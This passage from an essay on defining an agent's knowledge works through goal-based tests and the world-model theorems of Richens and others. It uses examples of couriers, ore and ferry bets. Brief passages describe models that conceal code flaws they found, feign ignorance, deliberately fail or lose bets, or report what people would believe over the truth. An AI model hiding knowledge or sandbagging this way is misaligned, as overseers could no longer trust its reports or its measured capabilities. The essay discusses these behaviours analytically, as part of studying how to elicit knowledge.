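Here λ is the cost of a unit of information. Someone who decides to learn nothing takes the same action whatever the facts are. When two options look equally good beforehand, the best strategy leads to random mistakes in a definite pattern. Suppose reaching the right hill is worth s and reaching the wrong one is worth 0. The probability of going to the right hill is then:

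e^(s/λ) / (e^(s/λ) + 1)

| Value of reaching the ore, divided by λ | Probability of choosing the right hill | Information acquired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 bits |

The more someone cares about the ore, the more she learns about it, and if she doesn't care at all, she learns nothing. Maćkowiak and colleagues mention politics as a real example, because people pay little attention to the facts when they personally have little at stake.

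Taken strictly, the theory implies that Alice would never have noticed the streams. Her actions are the same whichever hill holds the ore, and Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that it would be wasteful to learn a distinction that doesn't affect what one does. On both the own-preferences account and the averaging account, such a courier would know nothing about the ore. The two accounts would differ about the ore only if she had learned about it for some reason other than its use to her.

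An agent could come to know things that are no use for its current goals in several ways. A courier who looks to see whether a road is open can hardly help seeing the colour of the water beside it, although the theory assumes that people can pick out exactly the information they want. She may also have had different goals in the past. A prospector who becomes a courier doesn't forget where the ore is, even though she no longer has any use for it. And someone who expects her goals to change has a reason to learn things that are no use to her yet.

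What an agent knows depends partly on what it has wanted, but it can keep the knowledge after the desire has gone. This is some reason to expect a machine trained on a single objective to contain fewer facts like the one about Alice's ore than a person does. It is not a strong one, because training a network is different from choosing what to pay attention to, and a network may pick up useless facts along with useful ones.

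### Telling an agent what to pursue

Some agents take their goal as an input, as in the systems descended from Horde. We can tell such an agent to look for ore without altering anything else about it, and people who follow an employer's instructions are similar. If we give the instruction after the agent has finished learning, we change its goal late, as we wanted.

Changing an agent's goal by instruction works only for goals that the agent can accept. We may be able to set how strongly a chess program plays, but we can't tell it to find ore. An agent may also have learned a separate routine for each kind of instruction, with no routine using what another has stored. If a courier trained this way fails to find the ore when told to, she may still have information about it that she uses when told to stay out of the miners' way.

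We also have to assume that the instruction really becomes the agent's goal. Finke's models found flaws in computer code and kept quiet about them, which shows that a model can appear to pursue a task while holding something back. An agent that only pretends to look for ore could easily fail on purpose. The instruction may also give away information, as it would if we told the double to fetch ore "from up there".

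### Paying an agent in its own currency

Alternatively, we can leave Alice's goals alone and give her a reason to act on what she knows about the ore. The toll-keeper did this by letting her through only if she named the right hill. If we want to know how confident she is, the toll-keeper can use a proper scoring rule. Alice states a probability that the ore is in the east hill, and the toll-keeper lets her through with a probability equal to one minus her Brier penalty. If she is 80 per cent confident and says so, her chance of getting through, by her own estimate, is:

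0.8 × (1 − 0.04) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.84

If she claimed to be certain, it would be only 0.8, so she does best to be honest.

This works even for an agent whose goals we could never directly change without changing its beliefs, as long as we know something it wants and it understands the offer. The prize must also be worth the same to the agent wherever the ore is. Suppose the town will prosper only if the ore is in the east hill, and the double thinks delivering a parcel matters four times as much if the town is prosperous. She has no idea where the ore is, but she would do best to say "80 per cent" for the east hill, because that gives her a better chance of delivering the parcel in the case she cares about more. We would then wrongly conclude that she has evidence about where the ore is.

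On a clear morning, Alice is already certain to deliver her parcel, so no extra payment could raise her utility above 1. The toll-keeper therefore closes both roads first, so that the payment only gives back what Alice would otherwise have had. We also have to make the offer after the learning is over, because announcing the toll a week in advance would give the double a good reason to go and look at the streams.

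An agent may also prefer to look ignorant, like the machine Flint imagined that loses bets on purpose. If naming the right hill is worth r to Alice, she gives up r/2 on average by guessing, so she will guess if looking ignorant is worth more than that to her. To get her to name the right hill, we would have to offer more than twice what looking ignorant is worth to her, and with a deceptive machine we are unlikely to know how much that is.

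In the vault example, the owner would also have to know the right answer to reward it. If the owner rewards whichever answer the footage seems to support, a reporter that predicts what people would believe gets as much reward as one that reports the tampering. This matters less if we are only defining knowledge, because we can ask what the model would do if someone rewarded true answers, even if nobody can. The model would still have to believe that the rewards depended on the truth and not on what the owner thought.

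### Giving the information to someone else

We could also give Alice's information to a prospector and see what the prospector could do with it. The Blackwell order already treats information this way, as a source of signals that anyone might consult. We then don't need to change Alice's goals, because the prospector already wants ore.

A researcher can copy the internal state of a computer program and give it to another agent, which isn't possible with a person's memory. But the recipient has to be able to interpret what it receives, and may add knowledge of its own. Suppose Alice remembers the red streams but doesn't know they are related to ore. A geologist who received her memory would go straight to the east hill, although Alice would have had to guess even if she had wanted ore. This test would measure what the geologist can learn from Alice's memory. By the same standard, a tree would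 know about the climate because a scientist can learn about it from the tree's rings.

The brute-force method for giving Alice's knowledge to the paperclip maximiser overstates what she knows even more. It considers every physically possible version of the machine, including some that contain a complete atlas of the world's steel mines. These would pass the test easily, but they would contain far more knowledge than Alice could have given them.

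We could avoid this by choosing a recipient who wants ore, knows no more than Alice does, is no better at drawing conclusions, and can read Alice's memories as easily as Alice can. But that recipient would just be Alice with a different goal, so describing her would require the same division between goals and beliefs that the transfer was supposed to avoid.

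## What success over many goals proves about an agent's knowledge

Success at many different goals suggests that an agent knows a lot about its surroundings, though it could also come from luck or from goals that anybody could achieve. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that goes some way towards ruling out these other explanations. If an agent does well enough at a wide range of goals that take several steps, anyone who knows what it would do for each goal can work out how its environment behaves.

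### Goals with several steps

Richens and colleagues study agents with goal-conditioned policies, which choose each action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action.

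The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, either at the next time step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes a series of actions that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is unlikely to work, the robot does better to look for the engineer, so its choice reveals something about how likely each plan is to succeed.

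The agent doesn't have to be perfect. The theorem requires only that, for every goal up to a certain depth:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The agent's maximum failure rate, δ, limits its regret, which is how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. If δ is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80 per cent as often as the best possible agent, which may not be often if the goal is hard.

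### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

For example, a robot courier at a river might call a ferry by ringing a bell, with a probability of 0.3 that the ferry comes after each ring. We choose a number k and give the robot the goal of raising either a white or a red flag, then ringing ten times. It succeeds with the white flag if the ferry comes at most k times, and with the red flag if the ferry comes more than k times.

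The robot has to raise a flag before it starts ringing, so its first action commits it to a bet. After that, it can only keep going back to the landing to ring again. In the proof, any two different actions can serve as the flags.

| k | Chance that the ferry comes at most k times | Chance that it comes more than k times | Better flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Red |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Red |
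| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | White |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | White |

A perfect robot raises the red flag when k is 0, 1 or 2, and the white flag from 3 upwards. Someone who didn't know how often the ferry came could find the switch at 3 by asking the robot which flag it would raise for each k. Richens and colleagues turn the switch into an estimate of how often the ferry comes by subtracting a half and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 0.25.

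The estimate is 0.05 too low because ten attempts are too few to estimate the probability precisely. A perfect robot would switch at 3 for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 attempts, it would switch at 30, and the estimate would be (30 − 0.5)/100 = 0.295.

An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. If its failure rate is 0.2, it still has to switch at 3, because raising the white flag when k is 2 would succeed with probability 0.383, which is less than 80 per cent of 0.617. If its failure rate is 0.4, it could make this mistake, because 0.383 is more than 60 per cent of 0.617. The estimate would then be (2 − 0.5)/10 = 0.15.

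In general, suppose an action leads to a certain next state with probability P, and the agent has a failure rate of at most δ for all goals up to depth n. Richens and colleagues prove that:

error of the estimate ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, because it takes one step to raise the flag and two for each attempt. For a perfect robot, the largest possible error is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 0.14. This bound shrinks as the goals get longer, even for a poor agent. With 1,000 attempts, a robot that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one would still reveal the ferry's probability to within about 0.05.

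Rare events are an exception. With ten attempts, a perfect robot always raises the white flag if the ferry's probability is below about 0.067. It therefore doesn't need to distinguish a ferry that comes one time in fifty from one that never comes.

The person questioning the robot does not need to know the right answer. This would be useful for eliciting latent knowledge, and Richens and colleagues suggest using their result to extract world models from agents that know more than their supervisors. But the guarantee covers only agents that do well at the goals they receive. A robot could feign ignorance by switching flags at 7 instead of 3, and someone who didn't know how often the ferry came could not tell from the flags that anything was wrong.

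### A test on agents that sometimes fail completely

The proof assumes that an agent does reasonably well at every goal. Few real agents do, so Richens and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. Each agent wandered through it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from what it saw, and then used these estimates to plan for any goal. The researchers trained ten agents for each length of training and tried to recover the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. They used simpler bets than those in the proof, each a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures.

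Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The method still worked well for agents with enough training. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of training | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

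Longer goals hardly help with the agents trained for only 500 steps, probably because the method recovers the agent's own estimates, which were poor after so little experience. Richens and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem about beliefs. If an agent does well by the standards of its own world model, whether or not the model is accurate, the same method recovers that model. This version has to assume that the agent has a world model and acts fairly consistently on it.

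The experiment shows that the method tolerates some complete failures. The researchers gave these agents explicit world models, so the experiment doesn't show that agents develop them without being built to. The theorem covers agents of any design, but the researchers didn't test it here on an agent that had learned by trial and error without a model.

### Success that needs no model

The theorem requires goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next state without revealing anything about the probability of any transition.

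Suppose the robot can either ring the bell or blow a whistle, and its goal is to have the ferry come at once. It should choose whichever is more likely to work. It will choose the bell if the bell works 30 per cent of the time and the whistle 20 per cent, but also if the figures are 90 and 10 per cent. If both are equally likely to work, either choice is optimal, however often they work. Choosing the bell therefore puts no limit on either probability by itself, but it does show that the bell is at least as likely to work as the whistle. So the theorem doesn't imply that such an agent knows nothing.

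This helps explain what went wrong with an older and more famous result, the "good regulator theorem," which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Their paper's title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. If the title were right, success at one goal would be enough to prove knowledge.

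A courier who wants to keep her feet dry can wear waterproof boots every day and succeed without knowing whether it is raining. According to Richens and colleagues, Conant and Ashby prove that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible always does the same thing in the same situation. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed rule as a model, but the rule can be to do the same thing in every situation, so "always wear boots" counts as a model of the weather.

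In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, johnswentworth calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper perhaps the most misleading on any mathematics paper. The essay offers a repaired theorem, in which the regulator has to pass what it has learned through an information bottleneck. johnswentworth argues that this can force the best and simplest regulator to build a real model. Engineers also have a precise result of this kind, the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels a certain class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them. This principle is much narrower than the claim in Conant and Ashby's title.

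Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. They prove a broader theorem, that an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the model may be trivial, and in their view the observer imposes it on the system from outside. The courier's boots would pass this test, but a trivial model of the weather is not evidence that the courier knows anything about the weather.

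Giving an agent more goals makes trivial success harder. Boots keep the courier's feet dry, but they don't help her bet on whether it is raining. Similarly, no single flag is right for every k.

### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only if their failure rate is below one half.

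The limit is necessary for bets like these. If the robot tosses a coin to choose its flag, half the time it raises the one with the better chance, so it succeeds at least half as often as a perfect robot even if it knows nothing about the ferry. A robot that doesn't toss coins has no such guarantee. If it always raises the wrong flag when k is 0, it succeeds only 2.8 per cent of the time. The earlier result about a robot that succeeds a tenth as often as possible depends heavily on the assumption that the robot never chooses at random.

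Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see what state they are in. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can observe it. If the robot has no sensors and moves about and rings at random, it will eventually ring at the landing ten times, although it will never know it has. Its only real decision is which flag to raise at the start, and to choose well it must have the ferry's probability built into it in some way.

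Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals are about what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without knowing anything about the transitions. The vault example has a similar problem because the model is trained to predict footage. If two states of the vault always produced the same footage, predicting it well would not show that the model could tell the states apart.

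The result also assumes the robot has as much time as it needs. If the goals rewarded speed, moving at random might no longer be the best strategy, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might then be false.

The number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth because a goal can offer any combination of sequences as alternatives, but Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough. For example, the robot could bet either that the ferry will come on the next ring or that it will fail to come on the next s rings. The first bet succeeds with probability 0.3, and the second with probability 0.7 if s is 1, 0.49 if it is 2, 0.34 if it is 3, and 0.24 if it is 4. A perfect robot therefore bets on failure when s is 3 or less and on the ferry coming when s is 4. Seeing it switch there tells us that the ferry's probability is between about 0.28 and 0.32, a narrower range than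 we got from the bets on ten attempts.

### Diagnostic goals and average scores

Richens and colleagues state their theorem for agents that are competent at all goals up to a certain depth, but the proof uses very few of them. To find out how often the ferry comes, we only need the ten goals with k from 0 to 9. We can call these goals diagnostic, because the agent's choices on them depend on one particular fact. General agents aren't equally good at everything, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) extends this idea by constructing a separate set of goals for each transition. Competence at one set then supports a conclusion about that transition, even if the agent does badly elsewhere.

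This removes much of the difficulty of choosing weights when we ask whether an agent knows a particular thing. We only have to see whether the robot switches flags in the right place, without deciding how much ferries matter compared with roads. The different values of k play the same role as the thresholds that make up a scoring rule.

We still need weights to compare how much two agents know in total, because diagnostic goals show what each agent knows but not how much each fact should count. Recovering both agents' complete world models and comparing their average errors would not solve this, because an average that counts every transition equally favours whatever the environment contains most of, much as random goals favoured knowledge of pebbles. It would also take 20,000 goals in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, with ten bets for each of the 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible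 transitions.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result about averages of this kind. It requires the agent to have low regret on average over the diagnostic goals, not on each of them, and it allows random choices. For each bet:

regret = probability of choosing the worse bet × (difference between the two chances of success / larger chance)

If the robot chooses its flag by tossing a coin, its regret is 0.5 × (0.972 − 0.028)/0.972 = 0.49 when k is 0, but 0.5 × (0.617 − 0.383)/0.617 = 0.19 when k is 2. A low average regret therefore shows that the robot rarely makes bad mistakes, although it may still choose the worse bet when the two are almost equally good. In one case of Nayebi's theorem, if an agent's average regret is 2 per cent and the goals involve 1,000 attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 0.085.

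An average like this is little evidence that the robot knows any one fact. If the robot is completely wrong about one transition in 2,000, its average error rises by at most 0.0005. Nayebi remarks that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. Such a theorem also proves little about distinctions the goals seldom test.

The type of goal also matters. Nayebi shows that when an agent can't see the full state of the world, simple bets on whether something will happen may not reveal how likely the agent thinks it is. Suppose one courier thinks the river road has a 60 per cent chance of being open, and another thinks it has an 80 per cent chance. Both will bet that it is open. To tell them apart, we can offer each a choice between that bet and a lottery that wins 70 per cent of the time. The less confident courier should choose the lottery and the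 more confident one the bet. If we repeat this with ten lotteries, with chances of 5, 15 and so on up to 95 per cent, the more confident courier prefers the bet to eight of them, which gives an estimate of 80 per cent. Nayebi proves that low average regret over such choices is enough to recover the probabilities approximately.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) accept that an agent may know only part of its environment. They consider only the actions that an agent can use to bring about the results it intends. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. If the arm does well at most tasks that involve planning with such actions, its policy contains an accurate model of what those actions do. This success doesn't show that the policy also models what would happen if the arm tried to pick up a block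 from the bottom of a pile.

The theorem allows the agent to fail badly at a small proportion of tasks, but assumes that failing at one task doesn't make failure at another more likely. This seems unrealistic when the failures come from ignorance. A courier who doesn't know where the ore is will tend to fail at all the goals that depend on its location. If her failures cluster like this, her overall failure rate could be very low even though she knows nothing about where the ore is.

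### Lucky guesses and memory

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies awkwardly to Alice's ore because their agent sees the complete state of its environment, so no facts about the state are hidden from it. We can instead treat the ore's location as a fact about transitions, namely that digging in the east hill leads to finding ore with probability 1. The error bound is then zero, since P(1 − P) is 0. Any agent that meets the theorem's conditions must therefore bet correctly on finding ore in the east hill.

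But suppose a robot has no evidence about the ore and always acts as if it were in the east. If the ore is in fact there, the robot bets correctly every time, and we can recover the ore's correct location from its policy. Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy determines a world model. They say the agent must have learned that model, but a lucky guess can produce the same policy as learning would.

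Luck is a less plausible explanation when an agent has to get many things right. A robot that tossed a coin for each of the ten bets about the ferry would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, compared with a 1 in 2 chance for a single yes-or-no fact. This is why the averaging account had to consider both possible locations of the ore, not just the real one.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to succeed in several possible worlds. Nobody tells the agent which world it is in, so it has to work this out from experience. Suppose a notice at the depot says whether the river road or the ridge road is open, but the fork where the roads divide looks the same every morning. If a courier usually takes the open road, her memory at the fork must differ depending on what the notice said.

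Yamin and colleagues prove that the difference must be large if the courier does nearly as well as possible. Suppose that she always reaches the fork, that later rewards are not discounted, and that she loses the whole value of the delivery, which is 1, if she takes the wrong road. If her average loss is at most 0.1 in each world, someone who read her memory at the fork could tell which road was open at least 90 per cent of the time. A courier who always took the river road would lose the whole value in one of the worlds, so she would fail the test.

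The theorem does not require an agent to remember differences that never affect what it should do. If Alice's only goal is to deliver parcels, she does not need to remember the streams. If her goals also include reaching the ore, and she has to choose a hill after the streams are out of sight, her memory must differ between the two worlds. The distribution of goals therefore determines how much her success can prove about what she knows.

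But the theorems show only what an agent must know to do well at certain goals. It may know more, as Alice does about the ore.

Yamin and colleagues also give a condition under which an agent's memory contains enough to predict what each action would do. They use imagined goals as probes, such as a goal for which the value of each action equals the probability that it leads to a certain state. If the agent's memory is enough to estimate these values for every action, one can approximately decode the local transition probabilities from it. The memory must support estimates for the actions the agent rejects as well as the one it takes, which is a stronger requirement than choosing well.

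### What a policy contains and what an agent knows

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy contains a world model. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that they can't make deeper epistemological claims about what the agent knows. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the meaning of "world model" is still ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

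A robot might have a table that lists the right flag for each k. We could use the table to work out the probability that the ferry comes, but the number 0.3 would not appear anywhere in the robot. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner states that stand for things in the world might deny that the robot knows how often the ferry comes. This objection matters less on the averaging account, where a robot that reliably raises the right flags knows at least enough to win those bets.

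How much the robot knows beyond this depends on whether we use the ideal or the practical version of the account. Richens and colleagues point out that a complete world model would, in principle, be enough to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, so the robot would get credit for all of these goals under the ideal version. But the robot may be unable to do the planning. It might raise the right flags when asked to bet on the ferry, yet wait all day at the landing when told to reach the other side by noon, even though there was a bridge nearby. The practical version therefore requires us to test it on journeys as well as bets.

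An agent can also know something and still fail the bets. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate an agent that has a good world model but plans badly. Someone may know that the ferry comes three times in ten but be unable to work out whether it is likely to come more than twice in ten attempts. Examining the agent's internal states might reveal knowledge that its choices don't.

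An agent can succeed at every goal in its environment without knowing everything about it. Suppose that whenever the ferry lands, a bell rings and a gate opens at the same moment, and either one may be triggering the other. If the robot can't affect one without the other, the direction of cause makes no difference to any goal it could pursue there, so even perfect success wouldn't show that it knew the direction. The direction would matter if somebody disconnected the bell. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a model of what causes what. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. A measure that varies only the agent's goals will therefore miss some of what the agent knows, however the goals are weighted.
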